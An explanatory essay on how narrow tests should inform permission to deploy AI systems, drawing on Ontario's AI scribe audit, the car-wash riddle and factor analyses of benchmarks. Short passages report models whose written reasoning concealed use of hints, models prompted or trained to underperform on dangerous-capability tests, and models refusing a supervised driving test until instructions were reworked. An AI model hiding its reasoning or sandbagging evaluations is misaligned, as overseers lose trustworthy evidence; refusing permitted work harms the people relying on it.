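# Using narrow tests to decide where AI systems may be deployed

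## What is being decided when an AI system is tested for a job?

Before an AI system drafts contracts, reads scans or writes up medical notes, somebody usually tests it, and a developer, regulator or employer decides whether to grant a deployment permission, which allows its use for a stated purpose. The tests are often narrow, which means they cover one task, or a small family of tasks, under fixed conditions. A narrow test might consist of a recorded conversation to summarise, a batch of arithmetic problems or a single riddle. Hospitals, law firms and ministries have to decide how much weight to give such a test, which is harder when a system does well on most tests but fails one that looks easy.

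### A purchase in Ontario

Ontario, Canada, faced such a decision about AI scribes, programs that record a consultation between doctor and patient and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, created a list of approved vendors for doctors and other health professionals to buy from. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the evaluators' comments and reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors. Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Notes from nine included made-up information, such as a referral to therapy that nobody had mentioned, and notes from 17 left out key details of the patient's mental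 health for at least one of the two recordings.

The approved AI scribe vendors averaged 12 of 20 points for accuracy, although getting a drug's name right looks like the easy part of a scribe's work. They averaged 43 of 47 for clinical format, which included transcribing several speakers. High scores on other criteria could make up for low accuracy, which counted for 20 points out of 530, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points in total, with no minimum on any criterion. A bidder could therefore have scored zero on accuracy, system security and bias controls and still been approved, because the other criteria were worth 437 points.

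The auditors judged the evaluation inadequate, and those weights are hard to defend. Ontario may still have been right to approve some scribes. A scribe that sometimes gets a drug wrong may be useful to a doctor who reads and corrects every note, but it would be a serious risk in a clinic that files the notes unread. Two recordings are not enough to determine which of these uses the province was approving.

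### What the permission covers, and who gives it

The two recordings are a very small benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The clinic has different operating conditions, which are the inputs, users, tools, supervision and time span under which the system does its real work. They include patients with strong accents, a doctor running late, and months of daily use. The clinic is also a high-stakes use, meaning that an error can cause serious or irreversible harm, at least when someone later prescribes from the note.

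When an AI system is tested for a job, the decision is whether to permit a particular configuration of it in a particular workflow. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to specify the system's name and version, whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose), and the background conditions of the test, including its settings, available tools and computing budget. An employer also has to specify its own instructions to the system and who checks the output. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, similarly describe the unit of authority as "a deployment in a domain, not a model in general". On their account, the same underlying model may be acceptable for low-stakes drafting but off limits for autonomous diagnosis.

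Different bodies decide whether an AI system may be used. A developer decides whether to release a model and to whom. A regulator may control its sale for a given purpose, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with AI-enabled medical devices. An employer decides whether its staff may use it, sometimes within legal limits. Konrad and colleagues cite a New York City law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a recent bias audit, a public summary and notice to candidates. Courts occasionally decide too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a proprietary tool for scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend, subject to cautions.

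These permissions build on each other, and people can easily treat a permission at one level as evidence at the next. Ontario's doctors remain free to buy a scribe that is not on the list, or none. But Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes themselves, point out in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that physicians had been assured that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. A doctor who took the listing as a test result was relying mostly on the vendors' own statements. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit.

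Konrad and colleagues describe benchmarks as "evidence, not authorization". They mainly criticise the demand that developers explain a model's inner workings before anyone uses it, but the distinction applies to tests of any kind. They compare it with how surgeons are licensed. An examination result provides evidence about a candidate, but an institution decides whether to grant a licence, limits what the surgeon may do, monitors the outcomes and can take the licence away. Similarly, a high benchmark score doesn't make anyone answerable for what happens once a system is in use, and a low score doesn't prevent its use unless somebody with authority acts on it.

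### Skill, hazard and conduct

Ontario's recordings were a skill test, which checks whether a system can do useful work. Failing a skill test is a reason not to allow the system to be deployed, but how strong a reason depends on the work.

A hazard test checks whether a system can do something dangerous, so success counts against open release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The developers acted without proof of danger, on much weaker evidence than most employers would require from a skill test.

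A conduct test checks whether a system keeps to its instructions and limits and reports truthfully what it did. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, and conduct tests address its propensities. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Chen and others, who gave models hints and found that the models' written reasoning often did not reveal that they had used them. A model can therefore give a correct answer with a false account of how it reached it. This makes it harder for an employer to supervise the system by reading its explanations, even if its answers improve.

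People blur these distinctions when they say that a model "failed a safety test" because it succeeded at something dangerous. The kinds of test also interact, since a poor result on a hazard test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Researchers have shown that prompting or training can make models underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score on a hazard test can therefore count in favour of release only if there is also some evidence about the model's conduct.

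### Two ways to be wrong

A false grant permits a system that is unfit for the use, and a false refusal blocks one that is fit. In the Ontario case, a false grant mainly harms patients, through a wrong drug or a missing history in their records, but it also harms the doctor who relied on the note. A false refusal first harms doctors, who have long asked for help with their administrative burden, according to the Canadian news outlet CJME. It presumably also harms their patients, who get less of their time.

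Refusing to approve an AI product doesn't stop everyone from using it. In September 2024, before the approved list existed, an unapproved transcription tool caused a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital when it recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The auditors found that the province's civil servants used unapproved tools too. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website the government had approved, but it made up only 6% of staff use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025. The ministry had left many of the other sites unblocked, so the figure can't show what a firm ban would do, but it suggests that withholding approval alone changes less than one might hope.

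Whoever decides whether to deploy a system seldom suffers from both kinds of error. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share, while many of the harms from a premature release fall on third parties. One would therefore expect developers to lean towards false grants. Regulators plausibly lean the other way, because patients harmed by an approved product are easier to identify than people who would have gained from a refused one. This is a guess about incentives, and Supply Ontario, which approved 20 vendors on the evidence above, doesn't fit it. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

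A conditional permission limits use by task, user, place, supervision, volume or time. It is meant to reduce both the harm of approving an unsuitable system and the harm of refusing a useful one. Ontario had the beginnings of one. OntarioMD, which advised on the purchase, issued guidelines for doctors to review the notes by hand, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

### Three questions that people run together

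Much of the disagreement over failed tests comes from confusing three questions: what the result shows about the system, whether that result will hold in the intended use, and what the person deciding on deployment should do about it.

Wrong drug names appeared in the notes of 12 of the 20 vendors, which shows that the problem was common across products, but two recordings are too few to estimate the error rate of any one product. The results may also make the products look better than they are. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors observe that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the text, though nobody has shown that any did.

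Whether the errors carry over to the clinic depends on people as much as software. A doctor who was in the room may well notice a wrong drug. But Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Good test results can also fail to carry over. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes research in which people who used chatbots made no better decisions than people who relied on online searches or their own judgement.

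People who agree on everything above can still disagree about what to do. Supply Ontario accepted the auditors' recommendation to set minimum scores for future purchases. It rejected their recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, because it held that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. NHS England, dealing with the same kind of product, told health organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the UK regulator as Class I medical devices. No test score determines the choice between these policies, which depends on views about how much error a health service should tolerate and who should catch it.

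### The main positions

People who treat a simple failure as disqualifying often cite a case in which four well-known assistants were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They answered "walk", which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the example to a social media post. *The Car Wash Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a moderate position. It calls for care, rather than a ban, wherever the work depends on unstated requirements, arguing that a system which misses such an obvious one is probably missing others. This worry is serious in high-stakes use, because people are more likely to act on a subtly wrong answer than on an absurd one. But it assumes that absurd and subtle errors have a common source, which a single riddle can't establish.

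Others consider such tests nearly irrelevant. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the puzzle no longer works because it has spread online and the models have learned it. IBM sells AI systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though both observations are reasonable. But if models have learned the riddle, passing it now is no better evidence than failing it was before. And if changing a setting can make a model fail, a hospital has good reason to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

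Konrad and colleagues argue that permission to deploy an AI system should be limited to a specific use because AI capability is jagged, meaning that systems do well on some tasks but fail at others that look similar or easier to people. A blanket ban would therefore rule out uses in which AI outperforms the available alternatives, while a blanket approval would allow uses in which it is unreliable. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, drew a similar conclusion from a study that tested AI models on familiar cases with simple changes. He concluded that physicians should use AI to complement their expertise, not replace it, particularly in complex or high-stakes decisions.

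This position is the easiest to agree with but probably takes the most work to follow, because somebody has to describe each use, find a way to check it, and do both again when the model or the workflow changes. Konrad and colleagues assign this duty to whoever builds a model into consequential work. They say that if the output can't be checked, the system may assist a named, accountable person but may not act alone. That settles who is responsible, but it doesn't give a family doctor the means to test an AI scribe before subscribing to it. Whoever runs a central list like Ontario's could test scribes on the doctor's behalf, but Ontario's accuracy check used only two recordings and counted for 4% of the marks.

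## What does one failed test show about a system?

A failed test shows what a system did on one occasion. Ontario's evaluators could see that a note named the wrong drug, but not why. The scribe might regularly confuse drug names, it might have mistranscribed one word of one recording, or its vendor might have chosen poor settings. A clinic would respond differently to each, so it needs some idea of the cause before deciding what to do.

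### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. For an AI system, competence is what it can do, and performance is what it did on one occasion. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that machines, like people, can fail a task for superficial reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

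The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied the distinction between competence and performance to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that a model may perform below its competence because the task makes extra demands, because computation is limited, or because its internal processes interfere with each other. The paper also describes the opposite worry. A student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests, and the tutor starts to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures should lower our confidence in an ability, by an amount that depends on whether something else explains the failure equally well. They think an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that other evidence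 supports.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Because the definition requires reliable success, a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has the capability. A refusal doesn't settle it either, because the model may not have tried. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, similarly treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", which implies that a tester should look for an ability in more than one way.

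A vendor can explain away any failure by saying that the system wasn't performing at its full ability. This excuse deserves weight only if someone has changed the suspected cause, rerun the test and seen the failure go away. Even then, it may not help the buyer. If an AI scribe could name drugs correctly in another configuration, a clinic using the tested one still gets the wrong names.

### Which models failed the car-wash question

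It can be hard to find the cause of even a very simple failure, as the car-wash question shows. The question, which spread in February 2026, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and the right answer is "drive". Wunderlich put it to 53 models for Opper, which sells access to many models through one gateway, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single run, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive".

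Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on each model. Five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model, and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. The other 15 were right only some of the time. Among 10,000 human respondents, only 71.5% chose the correct answer, "drive".

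| Model | Single run | Correct in ten further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | drive | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | drive | 10 |
| GPT-5 | drive | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | walk | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | walk | 4 |
| Sonar | drive | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | walk | 0 |

Newer models still give different answers. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models from June 2026 or earlier, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In Opper's smaller polls, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 answered "drive", while GPT-5.5 answered "walk". The 35-model poll predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, so it can't show whether the best current models still fail.

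### Chance and wording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and repeat runs can check for this. Of the 42 models that failed Wunderlich's single run, 32 also failed all ten repeats, and the other ten succeeded between one and six times. A single failure was a fairly good guide to how a model would answer this question again, though it was misleading for GLM-4.7, which was right more often than not. A single success was a worse guide. Sonar passed the first time by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. It made the same argument in all ten repeats but concluded "walk".

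Wording is another possible cause of a failure, and testers can check for it by paraphrasing the question. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk" in one of Opper's polls. In another, where the question ended "Should I drive or just walk?", Opper reported that three of the four models answered "drive". GPT-5.5 was the only exception, so Opus 4.7 must have answered "drive". The change looks like an effect of wording, but with only one answer to each version, it could also be chance. A tester would need to run each version several times to tell which.

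Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did something close to this with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They phrased the question six ways, with the car wash 100 metres away, and compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive", which removes the randomness. Six of the seven models preferred "walk" on all six phrasings, so neither chance nor an unlucky choice of words explains their failure.

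### Does the model lack the ability?

The most damaging explanation for a failed test is that the system lacks the ability. Testers can check this by asking for the same knowledge in another way, and on the car wash question the model usually has it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare question 20 times out of 20. When the experimenter then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. This was a leading question, so it is weak evidence that the model would have corrected itself unprompted. But a prompt that made the model state its task before answering, without adding any facts, raised its score to 17 out of 20. A prompt that added facts instead, including where the car was parked, raised it only to 6.

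Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the same explanation at a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 questions that each hid an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that prompt calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of questions, and eight avoided it in fewer than 30%. The researchers then took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway. When they pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact on its own, each model got more than 90% of these cases right. They conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

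The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Wu and colleagues did not re-ask the questions where a model had carried out the task without raising a problem. Such answers made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model, and missing knowledge is most plausible in those cases. Pointing out the trap also gives away much of the answer. The researchers kept questions that a strong model had already failed, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use.

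Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. If a model fully accounted for the need for a car, distance should not affect its answer about the car wash. But the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car pushed every model towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount, but at short distances that wasn't enough for the six failing models. They switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. It would therefore be misleading to say that these models lacked the relevant knowledge or to call the failure a slip.

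The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" on all six phrasings, but mainly because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. A pass can therefore be as hard to interpret as a failure. Li and colleagues propose testing with pairs of questions, one where the hidden requirement applies and another where a small edit removes it, such as changing a couch to a lamp. They tested ten models on 100 such pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly whenever the requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials when the requirement had been removed. The human raters did so about 10% of the time.

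### Input format and harness

The best-known example of an input problem is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. Software converts text into tokens, which are chunks of characters, before the model receives it. The model has no direct access to the letters in each token, so it has to work out the spelling. Grzankowski and colleagues give "str", "aw" and "berry" as a possible division of the word. They compare the model's difficulty to a limit of perception, and say that it supports no strong conclusion about how well the model reasons.

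If a model miscounts the letters in a word, a tester can check whether the input format is the cause by typing the word with spaces between the letters, or by letting the model write a short program to count them. If the model then succeeds, the input format was probably at fault. The failure still matters to an employer who wants a system to solve crosswords, because users will type words without those spaces, but it matters much less to one who wants summaries of insurance claims.

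The harness is the software around the model in a test, including its prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on AI systems that take actions, defines such a system with the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". On that definition, a test score measures the model and the harness together.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which seems right,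 since a comparison needs a common harness. But anyone planning to use Astra with OpenAI's features would have badly underestimated it from that figure, and neither score is much evidence of how it would perform inside a hospital's own software.

A small change can also make a system worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests, on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, of the prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 state its task first. On its own, the prompt produced the right answer to the car-wash question in 20 trials out of 20, and then in 100 out of 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in real products, it produced 0 correct answers out of 20 in one and 6 out of 20 in the other. Settings may matter too. A user on Hacker News reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 answered "drive" with medium reasoning, whereas both scored zero in Wunderlich's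 ten runs at default settings. This is only an anecdote, but an employer could check it in a few minutes by rerunning the failed items in the setup that staff will use.

### Refusals

A system may also fail because it refuses the task. In September 2026, three engineers in San Francisco gave four models control of a rented Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones in a car park, with a person at the wheel ready to brake. According to Mondo's *ChatGPT sjeo za volan Toyote Corolle*, the models often refused on safety grounds once there were signs that the car was real. The engineers spent hours changing the instructions, and GPT-6 Astra eventually completed the course. The other three models moved the car only a few metres.

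It would be a mistake to count those early refusals as bad driving, and many people would consider them good conduct. Testers can avoid the mistake by reading the transcripts and reporting refusals separately from failed attempts. Refusals still matter to an employer, because a system that often declines legitimate work isn't much use. In a hazard test, refusals can also make a dangerous ability look absent.

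In the same experiment, a model sometimes took 10 or even 20 seconds to decide what to do while the car kept moving. Different instructions would not excuse this failure. Nobody should put such a model on a road, even if it could steer correctly given more time.

### Faulty tests

A system sometimes fails a test even though its answer was correct. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in published software, and automatic test cases check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems, just over a quarter of the set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, so passes were unreliable as well. OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models compete on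 the benchmark, but the research institute Epoch AI later rated the benchmark "Flawed" too.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked where it expected to find faults. But an employer who investigates a failure is also looking where faults are more likely. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty problems make up a growing share of their failures. A surprising failure by an otherwise strong system is therefore a good reason to check the answer key.

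The scoring can be faulty even when the question is sound. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the first scoring program searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any answer that discussed both as ambiguous, so every version of the prompt scored 0%, whatever the model had recommended. Li and colleagues had a language model grade answers to some of their paired questions. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when they told it which hidden requirement they were testing and that requirement no longer applied. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. Testers can catch many such faults by having a person solve the failed items and by giving the scorer a few answers they know are correct.

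### How far one failure should change an opinion

Once these checks are done, the strength of the evidence depends on how often unfit systems fail the test compared with systems that are fit for the job. Suppose an employer is 80% confident that a system is fit, as if it had been drawn at random from 1,000 systems, 800 fit and 200 unfit. The table uses invented failure rates for three tests to show what the employer should believe after the system fails one of them.

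| Test | Fit systems that fail | Unfit systems that fail | Chance that a system that failed is fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the job | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80% |
| Loosely related | 240 of 800 (30%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 57% |
| Core subtask | 16 of 800 (2%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 12% |

On the loosely related test, 420 systems fail and 240 of them are fit, which is 57%. The general rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds that the system is fit by the ratio of the two failure rates:

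odds after the failure = odds before × (failure rate of fit systems ÷ failure rate of unfit systems)

The odds that the system is fit start at 4 to 1. Failing the loosely related test multiplies them by 30/90, or a third, which gives 4 to 3. Failing the core subtask instead multiplies them by 2/60, or a thirtieth, which gives 4 to 30, or about a 12% chance that the system is fit. The rule doesn't take into account how easy the test looks or how silly the mistake was. An absurd failure should lower the employer's confidence only if unfit systems make that mistake more often than fit ones.

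Confidence in a system after a failed test depends heavily on confidence before it. An employer who began at 95% would still be 86% confident after a failure on the loosely related test, while one who began at 50% would drop to 25%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same failure and still disagree about the system.

Doubts about the test can greatly weaken the evidence that a failed system is unfit. Suppose the core-subtask item has a 10% chance of being faulty and failing every system. Fit systems would then fail it 11.8% of the time instead of 2%, and unfit ones 64% of the time. The chance that a failed system is fit rises from 12% to 42%. When fit systems almost never fail a sound test, even a small chance of a faulty item makes it one of the likelier explanations for a failure, so auditing the answer key can be more useful than running another test.

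This method's weakness is that nobody has measured how often scribes that are safe for a clinic fail the car-wash question, compared with unsafe ones. An employer has to guess these rates or find out how strongly failures on different tasks are correlated. Writing the guesses down is still useful, because anyone who wants to reject a system over one riddle then has to claim that suitable systems would rarely fail it.

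### Why repeating the test adds little

If a system always answers a particular question in the same way, repeating the question after a failure adds no evidence, because the system is certain to fail again. The chance that it is fit stays at 57% however many times anyone repeats the question. Multiplying the odds again for every repeat wrongly treats the failures as independent. Ten failures on the same loosely related riddle would then cut the chance that the system is fit from 80% to less than one in ten thousand.

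Real systems are somewhere between these extremes, so the first few repeats help, mainly by ruling out bad luck. Further repeats measure the same thing more precisely. In Opper's *10x run results*, one model that answered "walk" ten times kept giving much the same reason, that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. The ten runs are good evidence that the model applies a rule about short distances to this question, but they are hardly ten times as much evidence as one run about anything else.

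New test items are more informative. Li and colleagues also asked about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, with six phrasings of each. Across all three errands, the six failing models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly, so their problem was not confined to car washes. But all three errands need a car, and for most jobs an employer would learn more from ten varied examples of the real work.

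### "If it cannot do even this"

Many people would still say that a system that fails such an easy task can't do a hard one. Wunderlich argues this way when he asks how models that fail the car-wash question could handle business logic or multi-step workflows. His company sells tools that it presents as part of the remedy, but the argument is natural and worth answering on its merits.

When a person fails at one task, we can often infer that they will fail at another, because many human skills build on each other. A pupil who can't subtract will fail at long division. For an AI system, this inference requires either that the two tasks have the same order of difficulty for all the systems in question, or that the cause of the first failure would also operate in the second task.

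The evidence is mixed on whether questions rank in the same order of difficulty for different systems. Wu and colleagues found that the models that avoided most of their traps were also the stronger general reasoners, and that the weaker models tended to fail the same questions as each other. The failures of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, overlapped least with those of the others. On the car-wash question, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, was right ten times out of ten, while the later and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Ranking systems by this one question would be a poor way to decide which to trust with harder work.

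A shared cause is a more promising basis for generalising from one failure, but it usually supports a narrower conclusion. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on several kinds of hidden requirement. The models averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash riddle, and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds, such as whether a service is available. Failing the riddle is therefore relevant evidence for someone who wants a system to plan deliveries or repairs, but weak evidence for most other work. Similarly, the limit behind letter-counting errors would plausibly affect rhymes and anagrams, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a system can summarise a contract.

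We already reason like this about people. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion, in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. The 28.5% of respondents who would have walked to the car wash also made a mistake. We treat such mistakes as predictable and watch for them where they could do harm, without concluding that the people who make them can't read or are unfit for office work.

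When an AI scribe writes the wrong drug name, it fails at part of the job the clinic would use it for. The clinic can count that error against the scribe without inferring anything from one task to another.

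## Does failure on one task predict failure on others?

Failing a riddle suggests that a system will do badly at other work only if failures on different tasks tend to occur together. Researchers have compared many models' scores on many tests and found that a model that scores poorly on one benchmark will probably score below average on another. This is good evidence that failures are related, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular model will get wrong.

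### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind them all. Factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of this idea, splits each test score into two parts:

score = loading × ability + remainder

Factor analysis treats a system's score on a test as its hidden ability multiplied by a loading, plus a remainder. The loading is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to that test, such as confusing instructions. If all the scores are on a common scale and one ability underlies every test, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72, where 0 means no relation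 and 1 a perfect one. The analyst looks for loadings that reproduce all the observed correlations at once, and adds a second ability if one isn't enough. A general factor is a single ability that accounts for much of the difference between systems across many tests.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes the first two studies to apply factor analysis to language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found that scores on any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. They needed three factors to explain the correlations, and even then their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few language models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used 591 models from a public leaderboard. They found an average correlation of 0.73, and one factor accounted for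 66% of the variance in the models' scores.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor was enough to summarise the scores. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In tests of people, the first factor typically accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variance.

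If one factor explains 75% of the variance in a set of benchmarks, two typical benchmarks in the set correlate at about 0.75. If a model scores one standard deviation below average on the first, we would expect it to score three-quarters of a standard deviation below average on the second. This prediction is far from exact, because models with the same score on the first benchmark would still vary about two-thirds as much on the second as models in general.

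A model's score on a whole benchmark also predicts its performance on other tasks much better than its answer to a single question, such as a riddle. Suppose two tests have 100 questions each, and the questions within each test correlate with each other at only 0.1, which is enough to make the total scores quite reliable. If the two total scores correlate at 0.75, a single question from the first test would correlate with the total score on the second at only about 0.25.

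### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor has changed as developers built models differently. He compiled published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among those 19, one component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

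That figure partly reflects improvement over time. If toddlers and adults took the same tests, their scores on all the skills would correlate strongly, because the adults would be better at all of them. Early and late language models differ in a similar way. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress alone doesn't explain why the scores move together.

He then compared models released close together. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved away from a shared approach of building ever larger models and added new architectures, reasoning modes and training for code. He had only four later models. Their scores suggested a second factor, which separated models that reason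 at length from models that rely on recall, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to test it.

The sample is also very small, with only seven models per period. Krakauer's significance tests show that a general factor existed in both periods, but not that it weakened between them. His test for a turning point found one in early 2024, though he warns that this test can't distinguish a change in structure from a trend over time. The apparent weakening could also be due to the tests becoming too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when models all score near the top of a test, small quirks account for more of the remaining differences. The general factor may have weakened, but the analysis of 156 models suggests that it is still strong.

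Krakauer also argues that, once he removes the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. The ten correlations between his five tests then averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The five tests had nearly equal loadings, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five results. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation between tests to around −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off.

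The pairs that remained positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). So a model that does worse at competition mathematics than its general level would suggest will probably also do worse than expected at graduate science. This is tentative, since it is based on 19 models, but someone with a particular job in mind can use this kind of result.

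### Ability or size?

Kearns criticises studies of this kind for mistaking a model's size for an ability. Size is the number of parameters, the values that a developer adjusts during training. Larger models do better at almost everything, so what the tests have in common may simply be size. He examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he subtracted the effect of size.

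Size therefore explains some of the pattern, but much of it remains. In a conventional analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns then built a model in which size influences abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, and the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but his results suggest a different cause. When the model kept the curve but left out size, the factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale introduced by the curve seems to have caused the split. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

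The criticism matters even if the general factor reflects more than model size. Failures tend to occur together in a leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones, partly because the tiny ones fail at everything. An employer choosing between the flagship models of three developers should expect a weaker relation, since none of those models is tiny. But an employer who only wants to screen out very weak models doesn't need to know whether a low score reflects small size or low ability.

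The averages also don't show how much the correlation varies between pairs of tasks. In Kearns's data, two tasks that both required looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle called "Web of lies" correlated at only 0.11. Failing the puzzle would be weak evidence of trouble with the sports questions, even though both tasks belong to the same benchmark.

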